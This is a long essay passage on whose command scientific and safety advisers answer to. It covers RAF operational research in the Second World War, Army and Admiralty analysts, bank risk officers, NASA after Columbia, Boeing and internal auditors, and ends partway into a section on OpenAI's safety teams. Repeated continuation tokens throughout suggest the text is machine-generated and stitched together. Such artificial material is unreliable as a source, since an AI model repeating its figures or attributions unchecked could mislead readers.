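Dyson thinks Blackett would have spoken up, and he is probably right, since Blackett was already an open critic of the bombing. But Blackett's criticism did not stop the campaign. For some months after the destruction of Hamburg in the summer of 1943, Dyson himself still thought the strategy might work, and he gave up on it only during the failed attacks on Berlin. His estimate that the bombing did the Germans about half as much damage as the bombers had cost to build is a recollection, without a calculation that readers can check.

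Two studies support his position on the larger question. *The area bombing of Germany in World War II* (2017), which the *Journal of the Operational Research Society* accepted in 1997 and later put online, argues that misapplied operational research helped to justify the attacks on cities. It also questions how independent the section could be under a commander with such fixed views. Bissonnette finds that the section worked mainly on increasing the damage to Germany, largely to its cities, and less on reducing losses. He writes that the scientists could start their own studies, but the military authorities decided how to use them.

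Part of Bissonnette's evidence is a count of reports by the subsections that wrote them, which classes work on bombing accuracy as offensive and work on losses as defensive. This division is rough, because better navigation can serve both purposes. His broader conclusion does not depend on it and is compatible with Wakelam's. Scientists who improve the bombing of cities without outside advice, and whose commander gladly adopts their methods, are influential without being independent on the question of whether to bomb cities.

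So the two accounts conflict only over Dickins's willingness to challenge Harris on methods, and the record on that is mixed. Dickins recommended major changes in tactics, and Harris eventually agreed, but Dickins seems to have let the turret proposal drop. The accounts leave little to dispute about the choice of targets, since neither cites a report in which the section asked Harris to stop bombing cities.

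If Dickins had wanted to make that argument, he could have used his direct access to put it to Harris in private. He would also have had to convince the Air Ministry, which had issued the directive, and under the sections' usual rules he needed Harris's approval to send a report there.

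## What happened where wartime analysts reported elsewhere?

Harris could keep his scientists' findings inside Bomber Command because their section reported to him. Other British analysts reported to a laboratory or a central department, and in late 1943 the Ministry of Aircraft Production tried to take control of the RAF's scientists too. It failed, but the Army and the Navy both tried alternatives to the RAF's rule that analysts report to the commander they serve.

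### MAP's claim to the scientists

On 8 November 1943 Sir George Thomson, a professor of physics at Imperial College, became the first Scientific Adviser to the Air Ministry. Until then the Ministry of Aircraft Production (MAP) had been the RAF's main source of scientific advice, and it did not welcome him. Its Director of Scientific Research complained that Thomson's duties overlapped with his own. He pointed out that the operational research sections had recruited only from MAP, and that Watson-Watt, who advised the Air Staff on telecommunications, had in effect been on loan from MAP. He argued that because MAP produced the RAF's equipment, it should appoint and control all the scientists working for the Air Ministry.

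The director had some reason to complain about overlap. The Air Ministry had no eminent scientist of its own before Thomson, so the director had increasingly had to coordinate the sections with TRE, the radar laboratory, and with other scientific staffs. But his plan went much further than fixing the overlap, because Coastal Command's section and TRE would both have worked for MAP. When the two disagreed in 1942 about how high aircraft should fly when searching by radar, MAP could have settled the argument before the command heard about it.

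The Air Staff replied that operational research was a different activity from giving technical advice. It argued that many problems of operations and supply were outside the competence of MAP's scientists, and that making a section responsible to a commander did not fit the way MAP controlled its staff. It denied that MAP had an exclusive right to advise the RAF or any right to control part of it. It conceded only that, since the scientists would have to come from MAP for the rest of the war, a MAP representative would work at the Air Ministry to deal with staffing.

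Coastal Command's study of maintenance supports the Air Staff's point about competence, since knowing how to design an aircraft is not enough to work out how many mechanics a squadron needs. But the Air Staff's reply, as the Air Ministry's historians report it, was about who understood operations and who ran the RAF. It did not include the argument that a ministry might judge its own products too leniently. The historians were writing for the ministry that won the dispute, and MAP might have described it differently.

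The Air Ministry and the Ministry of Aircraft Production (MAP) put off the question of control until the end of the war. In the summer of 1945 they agreed to divide "user" advice from "producer" advice, largely at the suggestion of Sir John Slessor, a former head of Coastal Command who was by then in charge of RAF personnel. The division depended on the question being asked, so scientists in both ministries could work on the same radar set. MAP's scientists would advise on how to make it detect a submarine from farther away, and the Air Ministry's on how high to fly with it. The arrangement lasted less than a year, because the Ministry of Supply absorbed MAP early in 1946.

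### The Army's analysts under the Ministry of Supply

The RAF never tried the director's plan, but the Army tried something close to it. Anti-Aircraft Command, the part of the Army that defended Britain with guns and searchlights, took on Blackett as scientific adviser in September 1940, before he went to Coastal Command. He formed a group of physiologists, physicists, mathematicians and surveyors, known as "Blackett's Circus", to study how to aim guns at aircraft the crews could not see.

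The group spent much of its time on gun sites during the night raids on London. In one of its first studies, it compared the errors of accurately adjusted radar sets with the slope and surface of the ground and the presence of metal huts. It found that the surroundings were interfering with the radar, so the Army had to lay mats of wire netting around each receiver to give it a level, electrically conducting surface. Months of laboratory tests on good ground could have missed this problem.

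Blackett left in March 1941. The group went on studying anti-aircraft gunnery, but nobody suggested widening its work, according to *Operation Research and 21 Army Group* (Copp, 1994). In May the group joined with a radar school at Petersham to become the Operational Research Group of the Air Defence Research and Development Establishment, a laboratory under the Ministry of Supply.

The group's work did widen after the move, and by May 1942 it was studying military operations beyond air defence. General Sir Frederick Pile, the head of Anti-Aircraft Command, wrote in his despatch in The Gazette that the group's work had been so valuable that it expanded to cover all forms of land warfare. But the Air Ministry's historians say the group dealt mainly with improving new weapons and equipment, and Copp says its place in the Ministry of Supply ensured that it had very little direct connection with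 the Army.

One would expect this to happen to analysts in a laboratory, but opposition within the Army was also an obstacle. The Army had appointed its own scientific adviser, the physicist Sir Charles Darwin, in May 1941 according to Copp, or a year later according to the Air Ministry. His terms of reference allowed him to suggest "methods of waging war", but the directors of the Army's branches, who sat on the Army Council, were quite opposed to scientists interfering in operations. They would presumably have objected wherever the scientists worked.

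By early 1942 the War Office, the department that ran the Army, shared control of the group with the Ministry of Supply. Hansard (1942), the record of debates in Parliament, reports that in August an MP asked which officer was responsible for the work of the operational research sections. The Minister of Supply named both the Scientific Adviser to the Army Council, Darwin's post, and a controller in the Ministry of Supply. The minister said that seven sections were at work in Britain and the Middle East and that others were forming.

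Joint control gave the analysts an ally in the War Office. Darwin pressed for sections overseas and got permission for them in November 1942. At home, he and Basil Schonland, the South African physicist who ran the group, approached the Army's training schools. Schonland set up a signals section on his own initiative. He also started a section at the airborne school, with the help of a general he had worked with on an earlier raid. Schonland had to win each school's cooperation, which a commander could have ordered. Some of the group's advice had only partial success. The group wanted the Army to use very high frequency radio over short distances to relieve crowding on the existing frequencies, but new equipment for the Army had a low priority.

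In February 1943 the analysts separated from the laboratory and became the Army Operational Research Group. They may not have left the ministry altogether, since The National Archives' *Military Operational Research Unit, successors and related bodies* lists the group's papers under both the Ministry of Supply and the War Office. The group now had sections for infantry, field and anti-tank guns, army-air operations and mines, and it later added one to develop ways of studying large battles. The infantry section, which tested weapons and analysed tactics at the infantry school, became one of the most important. Some of this expansion had begun while the laboratory was still in charge, so the separation can't explain all of it.

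### The Army's analysts at the front

In the summer of 1942 the Army attached a section to its general headquarters in Cairo, but leaving the laboratory did not get the scientists any closer to the fighting. When they proposed a study of anti-tank guns, they were told that it could be done only in the battle area, and that no officer from the headquarters except the commander-in-chief could go there. Blackett had wanted scientists at a headquarters because the records were there, but the evidence the Cairo section needed was elsewhere.

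A section sent to Italy in 1943 had similar trouble. It produced 15 reports, 12 of them on the accuracy and effects of artillery fire, but had no way to get local commanders to pay attention. One member wrote that a new kind of unit struggles "unless it is lucky enough to have a powerful sponsor". Another member finally interested Eighth Army headquarters with a study of how fast soil dries in the Po Valley.

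Charles Ellis, who had succeeded Darwin, tried to prevent a repeat of this in the invasion of France. He proposed that 21 Army Group, the British and Canadian force, have a senior scientific adviser with ready access to its chief of staff, and a research section with its own vehicles and clerks. The Army Operational Research Group in England would support them. When Ellis asked General Bernard Montgomery whether he would like scientists to observe his battles, Montgomery is said to have replied, "I observe my own battles." He still accepted the adviser and the section, but he refused a formal link with the group in England because he would not let outsiders see operational information.

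Schonland became the adviser, with the rank of brigadier. In theory this put him level with the heads of Montgomery's intelligence and operations staffs, a better position than Dickins had at Bomber Command. Ellis also promised him any member of the group in England he wanted, at short notice. Schonland therefore had a place at a commander's headquarters and could draw on a central group of scientists, though they had to join the army group before they could see its information.

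The section still had to find its own work at first. When it assembled in Normandy in late June 1944, nobody at Second Army headquarters was interested in operational research, and Schonland was still in England. The scientists drove to the front, discussed what they had seen, and chose to study how to locate enemy mortars and how shells damaged tanks. The Second Army approved both projects. Having an adviser higher up probably helped the section survive, but it got its ideas from being close to the battle.

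John Fairlie, a member of the section, had already reported on the landings of 6 June. He found that self-propelled guns firing from the sea at one Canadian beach had done no serious damage to the defences, although the gunners had followed their doctrine. The bombardment as a whole had left those defences substantially intact when the infantry landed. According to Copp, the navy, the air force and the Royal Artillery did not want to hear this. Fairlie worked for the army group's headquarters, so none of them employed or commanded him.

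### Judging Bomber Command from outside

On the night of 7 July 1944 Bomber Command attacked Caen to help the Army take the city. The ground battle afterwards was as tough and costly as earlier ones. Michael Swann and H. A. Sargeaunt, two members of the Army's section, studied on their own initiative what the bombing had achieved. They included some diplomatic remarks about German disorganisation and morale in their report, but showed that the bombing had made little difference to the battle.

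Schonland took the report to Montgomery's chief of staff, who ordered the section to study all later heavy bomber attacks in support of the Army. The headquarters wanted its own assessment, independent of the air force. Schonland thought it important for an army commander to have his own advisers on air matters, and he directed this work personally because it was sensitive.

Analysts who did not answer to Harris could report that one of his raids had achieved little, and their own headquarters responded by asking for more such reports. The Army was not neutral either, since the bombing was meant to help it and it might have blamed the airmen for its own slow progress. But the section had examined the ground after the attack, and its critics could do the same. Harris's scientists also reported unwelcome numbers when they studied the railway raids, so the comparison doesn't show that they would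 have hidden the result at Caen.

In the bombing of Germany, too, people outside Bomber Command assessed the effects of its raids. The Ministry of Home Security, which dealt with civil defence, had studied what German bombs did to British buildings. Its R.E.8 branch used this work to estimate what British bombs were doing to German factories. The scientists measured damage on aerial photographs, then estimated the lost production from the losses that similar damage had caused in Britain. They also estimated how long a factory would take to restart and advised on bomb loads.

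R.E.8 could therefore study a subject that Bomber Command's section did not. Its estimates depended on German factories recovering much as British ones did. It was not fully independent, since the Air Ministry's Directorate of Bomber Operations supervised its work and the Air Ministry took it over in early 1944. Still, it had a different employer from the command for most of the war, and it could do much of its work from photographs, without the command's files.

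Other outsiders did need the files. In his Web of Stories interview, Dyson recalls that Blackett and other leading scientists never visited Bomber Command's section. He says the command's secrecy worked mostly against people like Blackett, not against the Germans. Dyson was too junior to know every reason for this, and he admired Blackett. But under the RAF's rules, a commander could keep a critic out without giving a reason.

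### The Admiralty's analysts in London

The Navy kept its analysts together in London. Blackett became the Admiralty's Chief Adviser on Operational Research on 10 December 1941, according to the catalogue of his papers. His group, according to The National Archives' *Admiralty*, reported directly to the Vice-Chief of the Naval Staff, one of the Navy's most senior officers, and analysed past operations to improve weapons, tactics and strategy. It concentrated on U-boats but also worked on gunnery, mining and radar. The group sometimes sent observers to naval commands and overseas units, but attached no permanent sections to them.

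This arrangement suited questions that no single naval commander could settle, such as the best size for a convoy. INFORMS lists two studies of convoy size under the Admiralty's operational research, although Copp associates the work with Coastal Command.

The question mattered because, if merchant ships keep the same distance apart, the area a convoy covers grows in proportion to the number of ships, but its perimeter grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose two convoys, each with 40 ships and six escorts, combine into one with 80 ships and 12 escorts. The perimeter is now √2, or about 1.41, times as long as that of one original convoy, but there are twice as many escorts, so each mile of perimeter has 2/√2, or about 1.41, times as many escorts as before.

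The calculation leaves out much, including congestion in the ports and the danger of exposing so many ships to one group of U-boats. Even if it is right, the officer in charge of one convoy couldn't have acted on it, because he didn't decide how many other convoys sailed or where their escorts went. The Admiralty could make those decisions. It was a government department, but it also directed operations at sea, so a scientist in its London headquarters was closer to the people giving orders than he would have been in the Air Ministry.

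A central position also helped with the supply of weapons. When Joubert wanted Torpex for Coastal Command, Blackett could help him from the Admiralty, where a separate department influenced the supply. A section that knew only its own commander's needs would have had more trouble weighing them against everyone else's. But moving to the centre did not make Blackett impartial about the bombers' share.

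The group was farther from daily operations than the RAF's sections, but its close relationship with Coastal Command's section partly made up for this. The Air Ministry's historians call that relationship particularly fruitful. E. J. Williams, who had done the depth-charge study at Coastal Command, later followed Blackett to the Admiralty. The Navy therefore benefited from analysts who had worked beside a commander, although it did not permanently attach its own analysts to commanders.

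The reporting arrangements are hard to compare because Blackett led groups at Anti-Aircraft Command, Coastal Command and the Admiralty, and people valued his work in all three. A strong leader whom senior officers trusted may have mattered more to the groups than whom they reported to. Even at the Admiralty, Blackett had to compete for staff. A letter of April 1942 gave him "the full services" of his deputy, Edward Bullard, but said Bullard must continue some of his other work.

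The US Navy combined central direction with field postings. Its Operations Research Group had a headquarters in Washington and a research centre, and its members worked with the commands guarding the American coast, at anti-submarine and Pacific bases, in London and with the Army Air Forces. The RAF could in principle have done the same, with scientists stationed at each command but belonging to one organisation, but each commander would then have had to share control of his advisers with someone in London.

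### RAF sections without a common head

In October 1941 the Air Ministry set up an Operational Research Centre in London under the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff for operations. It distributed reports and kept in touch with outside organisations, including those in the United States and the Dominions. But it had no authority over the sections, and its work was more administrative than scientific.

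The meetings at the Air Ministry became less and less frequent, stopped after February 1943 and resumed in January 1945. The almost two years without a meeting included most of the campaign in the Bay of Biscay, the winter attacks on Berlin and the invasion of Normandy. The National Archives' *Operational Research Committee* lists minutes of 21 meetings between October 1941 and January 1946, presumably the same series.

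The scientists found other ways to talk to each other. Senior ones met on the Prime Minister's committees on U-boats and night air defence, and Darwin chaired a few half-official meetings of scientific advisers at the Royal Society in 1943. TRE held informal discussions, known as "Soviets", that the sections found invaluable. Experienced people also moved between commands and took their methods with them. R. S. Capon of MAP, who recruited for the sections, kept them in contact with the laboratories throughout the war. None of these people could tell two sections to share a problem, or move a scientist to where he would be most useful.

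The study of manpower probably suffered from this. Coastal Command's section began with theoretical work on how many men a given amount of flying required. In early 1942 Fighter Command's section started its own investigation, found hardly any statistics, and visited eight stations to collect them. Bomber Command's section later formed a group to study manpower as well. The Air Ministry's historians thought this work needed more unified direction, but they don't say how much effort the sections duplicated. Some repetition was sensible because a night-fighter squadron and a patrol squadron work differently. But 19 months passed between Coastal Command's main report, in November 1942, and the creation of an Air Ministry branch to deal with such problems across the RAF.

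The section in the Middle East was another missed opportunity. It reached full strength only after the Battle of El Alamein in late 1942, but the most intensive air operations took place during the preparations for that battle. The historians also think the Air Ministry could have done more to set the size of overseas sections and to explain their purpose to the commands. A central head with authority over staffing might have sent people to Cairo sooner, though scientists were scarce everywhere and the home commands would have resisted losing theirs.

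Central control over postings could also do harm. In South-east Asia, a scientist named G. M. Lawrence recommended changes to the organisation of a transport group. His superiors recalled him to Britain just as his work was beginning to show results. The group had depended on him alone for operational research, so that work stopped for a time.

### Larnder's rules for sharing findings

Larnder wrote his rules for Coastal Command's reports in June 1943, four months after the central meetings lapsed. He called serving the command a section's "absolute and paramount duty" and expected many of its findings to be "parochial". Other commands, ministries and laboratories could learn from some of them, and he said the section should ask for permission to pass those on.

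Once a commander agreed, the Operational Research Centre normally sent a report to a very wide readership. Larnder expected the air staff's covering letter to make officers and scientists elsewhere take the report more seriously. He was probably right about findings that the command liked.

Larnder's rules made it harder to share findings about failure. Suppose three commands misuse the same radar set in the same way. Each section finds the mistake, and each commander corrects it. If the sections then follow his advice and tell outsiders only about the best method, nobody in London learns that all three commands made the same mistake. The shared mistake might come from a fault in the training manual or the design of the controls, which no single command could discover from its own experience.

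But there was good reason for this discretion, because a commander who expects his scientists to report his failures to London may stop inviting them to meetings or showing them his records. Sending every critical draft to the Air Ministry might have given London more reports with less information in each. The paper applied only to Coastal Command, so other sections may have been more or less strict.

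Larnder gave no procedure for appealing to a higher authority when a commander refused permission. The Air Ministry could have allowed such appeals in a few serious cases without otherwise reducing the commander's control.

### Thomson's appointment

In the summer of 1943 Sir Henry Tizard, the scientist who had led the pre-war committee on air defence, told the Chief of the Air Staff that the Air Ministry was the only Service ministry without a full-time scientific adviser. The Admiralty had Blackett, and the Army had Ellis. The Air Staff agreed that it needed a scientist of high standing to guide operational research at the ministry and in the commands. Thomson took this post, which MAP resented, in November.

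Thomson answered to the Vice-Chief of the Air Staff. He was to examine air operations, including their methods and equipment, and advise the Air Staff. He also represented the Air Staff on scientific matters and sat with the other Services' advisers on a new committee on technical warfare. To avoid a clash with MAP, the Air Staff had stressed that requests for equipment and questions about its development or supply need not go through him. His terms of reference also gave him no control over the operational research sections.

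Thomson did get some staff in January 1944, when a Deputy Directorate of Science replaced the Operational Research Centre. It took over the Centre's work and added a few first-rate scientists who could investigate problems for him. Cecil Gordon joined him from Coastal Command, and that June the directorate formed its branch for manpower and maintenance. Gordon could now work on problems across the RAF, including the length of a technician's working week and the duties of men on air stations. Near the end of the war the Air Ministry also created units to collect the data he needed.

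This was an improvement on a centre that mostly circulated reports, but it did not change the basic arrangement. Thomson could investigate a problem that crossed several commands and advise the Air Staff about it, but he could not direct Harris's scientists to investigate it for him. The Air Ministry's historians describe the result by borrowing a remark Tizard wrote in another context, about a healthy body with many local centres of movement, which "has no head to control its overall rate of activity and growth". They conclude that the RAF never found a satisfactory system of central coordination during the war.

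Thomson resigned in December 1944, after 13 months. The settlement with MAP the following summer gave his post control of all the research sections in the Air Ministry and the RAF's commands, but the post was empty. The Air Ministry did not appoint a successor until 1946, when it chose H. R. Hulme, an astronomer who had followed Blackett as head of the Admiralty's operational research.

So nobody learned how a central scientific head would have worked with powerful wartime commanders. The government did move further towards central control in peacetime. Hansard's *operational research co ordination* records that in 1964 the Defence Secretary, Peter Thorneycroft, put the three Services' separate operational research under his own Chief Scientific Adviser. He planned to concentrate most of the work and staff at the Army's establishment at West Byfleet in Surrey. By then there were far fewer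 daily operations to study, so there was less to lose by moving the analysts away from the commanders.

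## What do banks, NASA and Boeing show about where risk staff report?

Britain's wartime services tried only a few reporting arrangements, but banks offer more cases. Many banks have a chief risk officer, an executive who monitors risk across the whole bank. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, some of these officers reported to the board of directors and others to the chief executive.

### Chief risk officers in the financial crisis

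A chief executive who wants sales and profits to grow may not welcome a warning that the growth is dangerous. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, therefore expected banks to survive the crisis better if the risk officer reported to the board. They studied 372 US banks using company filings for 2006, the last full year before the crisis, but had reporting lines for only 85. These were mostly larger banks, because smaller ones rarely published such details. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of the 85 and to the chief executive at six.

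Aebi and colleagues mainly looked at shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Over those 18 months, $100 invested in the average bank among the 85 shrank to about $74. They then estimated how returns varied with the risk officer's reporting line, after allowing for size, capital, past returns and other features. In their basic model, compared with banks that had neither reporting line, shareholders ended up with about $24 more per $100 invested if the risk officer reported to the board, and about $28 less if he reported to the chief executive. The results for profits went in the same direction.

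A gap of $52 per $100 is too large to take at face value. The reported statistics are compatible with a gain of about $7 to $41 for reporting to the board, and with a loss of between almost nothing and about $55 for reporting to the chief executive. The model also used 16 explanatory variables for 85 banks. With so few banks in each group, one unusual bank can change the group's average a lot. If one of the seven did $70 worse than expected for some unrelated reason, it would lower the average for all seven by $10.

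The comparison group is also a problem. Most banks at the time had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer and had no influence on strategy. Taken literally, the results mean that having a risk officer report to the chief executive was worse than this weaker arrangement. A conflict of interest with the chief executive can't easily explain that, because a head of risk two levels below the chief executive was presumably no freer to object. The six banks may have had something else in common that explains the result.

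The banks also chose their own reporting lines. A cautious board might both ask to hear from the risk officer directly and keep the bank away from bad mortgages. The reporting line would then reflect the board's caution rather than cause it. The losses cannot have caused the reporting lines, which date from 2006, but Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out other hidden differences. They also warn that the arrangement they favour may somewhat reduce a bank's performance in normal times.

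Boards were not always cautious, either. Among all 372 banks, those with more independent directors did somewhat worse in the crisis, perhaps because their boards had pushed for higher returns beforehand. Among the 85, having a board risk committee was associated with a return about $31 lower per $100, offset by about $5 for each meeting that year. By those estimates, banks with a committee did better than banks without one only if the committee met more than six times a year, and the average was about four.

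### The standing of the risk officer

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked at the risk officer's importance inside the bank and left the reporting line out. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each bank and year they recorded six things:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
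- whether he was an executive officer
- whether he was among the five best-paid executives
- how his pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined these into one index, with weights that captured as much as possible of what the six had in common.

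Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger by tail risk, the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7 per cent. Between 1995 and 2010, a bank one standard deviation higher on the index had tail risk about 5 per cent lower the next year, which would make the average fall about 4.4 per cent. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the reduction was about 13 per cent. Banks that scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it.

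This is firmer evidence than the comparison of seven banks with six, but the direction of cause is still uncertain. Banks with heavy losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli take this to suggest that a bank's habits are fairly fixed. A bold bank may take large risks and also appoint a weak risk officer, without the officer affecting how much risk it takes. Comparing the same bank across years removes the effect of its permanent habits, but a bank that becomes more cautious may cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations are partly true.

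Some people in banking doubted at the time that the reporting line mattered much. A Risk.net article, *Reporting for duty*, pointed out that the head of risk at Goldman Sachs reported to the chief financial officer, yet the bank had written down $3 billion on subprime mortgages, considerably less than most of its Wall Street peers. But one bank is weak evidence, and Goldman's risk staff were still outside the business they were checking, because a chief financial officer doesn't run the trading desks.

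Both statistical studies are relevant to independence and rank. Neither traced a risk officer's warning through to a decision, so they cannot show whether officers who reported to the board got their advice accepted faster or more often.

### Who paid NASA's safety staff

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. It traced the weakness of NASA's safety staff to the early 1960s, when the human space flight programme funded the office that was meant to check the programme's reliability. By 1963 that office had disappeared from the organisation charts.

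NASA had already tried changing the reporting line. After the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's Administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office that July, but its head did not get the direct authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on the programmes and field centres for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that safety offices at the field centres got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw, but NASA did not centralise the funding.

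By 2003 NASA's safety office had reported to the head of the agency for more than 16 years, but the shuttle programme still bought safety services from the centres, and how much it could buy depended on its own budget. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one division chief represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety. Before each launch he ran a review for headquarters that included his own work for the programme.

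The investigators concluded that this dependence made it harder for the safety staff to give independent advice. The staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis, so they had to either approve the programme's engineering or argue in a meeting against people who almost always knew more. They attended the main meetings about *Columbia*'s foam strike but were largely silent. Coastal Command's scientists had missed the meeting where the 600-pound bomb was chosen, but NASA's experience suggests that attending such meetings is of little use to staff without their own figures.

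### The engineers who asked for pictures

The handling of the foam strike also bears on whether advice reaches decision-makers in time. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team tried to work out how badly the foam had damaged it. They asked for images of the shuttle, but programme managers refused. The engineers therefore had to prove that the crew was in danger without the evidence those images might have provided.

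The team had little direct connection to the Mission Management Team, which made the decisions during the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered this the most compelling single reason for the poor communication. Engineers at two NASA centres set out their worries in emails that never reached the managers. The team's own 40-minute briefing at a lower level was reduced to a three-minute item at the managers' meeting. One caution lost was that the engineers had used a damage model on debris about 400 times larger than the objects it was designed for.

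Changing whom the engineers reported to would not have solved this alone. They also needed a quick way to reach the managers running the flight, much as Dickins could see Harris at any time. A safety office at headquarters with its own budget might have backed their request for images, but only if it had heard about the request and could act during the 16-day mission.

### NASA's technical authority

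The investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. Only it could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The investigators also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

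NASA listed 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone without review for ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, in a report by the journalist Graham Warwick.

This authority would have gone well beyond what the RAF gave its scientists, who could advise a commander but not stop an operation. The investigators pointed to three organisations that already separated technical decisions from cost and schedule: the US Navy's submarine safety programme, its nuclear reactor programme, and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force. The Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Launches involving the Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9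 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches.

The comparison is encouraging, but the investigators chose organisations with good records and did not look for independent authorities that had failed. The launch figures came from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and military and commercial launches differ in ways other than who checks them. The Navy programmes also had long training, strict record-keeping and a reactor director who served for at least eight years. The Navy's reactor programme made safety the job of the engineers who set the technical requirements, not of a separate office. At NASA, by contrast, system safety specialists were so far removed from mainstream engineering that they had little effect on design.

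NASA accepted in its own follow-up review that its safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence. It had to produce a detailed plan for the technical authority before the shuttle flew again. It also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which by 2004 was running independent tests, analysis and reviews across the agency, according to NASA (2004). In 2005 a task group led by two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, accepted the plan, though seven of its members complained that NASA's leaders still showed some of the old weaknesses. NASA later gave the authority to senior engineers and safety officials at its field centres, who were not funded by the programmes they checked.

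The shuttle then flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. That record is too short to say much about the reform. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and if the risk had stayed exactly the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been

(111/113)^22 ≈ 0.68.

NASA had also redesigned the part of the tank that shed the foam and started inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so even a longer run of safe flights would not have shown whether the technical authority helped.

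### Boeing's reorganisation

Boeing changed its reporting lines after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Its engineers had reported mainly to the heads of the businesses that built and sold the aircraft. In September 2019 the board recommended that engineers throughout the company report instead through the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. Boeing also created a product safety organisation, whose head reported to both the chief engineer and a new board committee on aerospace safety. The changes were meant to ensure that engineers who raised problems would no longer depend for their careers on the executives trying to deliver aircraft on time.

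On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to secure the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, but nobody recorded its removal as required, so nobody checked the bolts afterwards. The investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. They also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government regulator, for failing to deal with repeated problems in Boeing's record-keeping.

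The accident is a poor test of the engineers' new reporting line, because the mistake was in factory work, not in a design that an engineer wanted to question. It is stronger evidence against the safety organisation, which was supposed to look across the whole company and had reported to the board committee for over four years. A board committee can act only on problems that somebody in the factory notices and reports.

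An expert panel that Congress had ordered the FAA to convene produced more direct evidence in February 2024. The panel had begun work before the door-plug accident and did not investigate it. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. It also looked at the Boeing employees who approve designs and inspections on the regulator's behalf, and who can therefore hold up their own company's aircraft. Boeing had reorganised their management, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but the panel thought retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough.

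### The internal auditor's divided line

Internal auditors check their own company's finances and procedures. Under the standards of their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, the head of internal audit reports to the board on the substance of the work and to management on administration. The board, usually through an audit committee, approves the audit plan and budget, receives the findings, and has the final say on the head auditor's appointment, dismissal and pay. A senior executive, often the chief executive, handles everyday matters such as expenses, office space and personnel procedures.

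The division depends on what counts as administration. For the RAF's scientists, it included pay and grading, and the ministry whose equipment they often assessed controlled both. The auditors' standards leave routine administration to management and give the board the powers that could be used to punish an auditor. After 1986, NASA's safety office had a reporting line to the top of the agency but no separate budget. Boeing's delegated inspectors had new managers, but their pay was not fully protected. An audit committee that let the chief executive set the auditor's budget would make the same mistake.

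The divided line also makes advice easier to use, because the auditor works inside the company and can take an ordinary problem straight to the executive who can fix it, without waiting for the next board meeting. The board matters most when that executive refuses to act or is himself the problem. The board is a weaker safeguard than it looks if the directors rely on the chief executive for information or are reluctant to cross him.

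After the financial crisis, American bank regulation moved towards having risk officers report to two bosses. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* describes proposed rules under which the risk officer would report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. This arrangement protects a risk officer less than the auditors' arrangement does, unless the rules also specify which boss can dismiss the officer.

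Laws like this help researchers because they force some banks to change and leave others alone. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues use the Dodd-Frank thresholds this way in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, which avoids much of the problem of banks choosing their own arrangements. But the thresholds determine only whether a bank must have a committee and a risk officer. To test the effect of the reporting line, a regulator would have to make some banks' risk officers report to the board and leave similar banks' officers under the chief executive.

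## Whom do safety teams at AI companies report to?

At OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, the safety teams report to an executive responsible for both research and safety. A group of senior staff advises the company's leaders on whether a model is safe enough to release. The leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

OpenAI is a useful case because in the second half of 2026 it moved its safety teams, had a serious accident in its own tests, held back a model it had planned to release, and agreed to let outside evaluators in. Its reporting line may not be typical, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI make their own arrangements.

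### Safety moves under research

In May 2024 OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems aligned with their intended objectives, less than a year after creating it. Two of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company that month, and some members moved to other groups, according to Carrier Management (2024).

Another team, Preparedness, assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In December 2025 the company advertised for a head of preparedness. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), the head would run the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for tracking capabilities that could pose severe risks.

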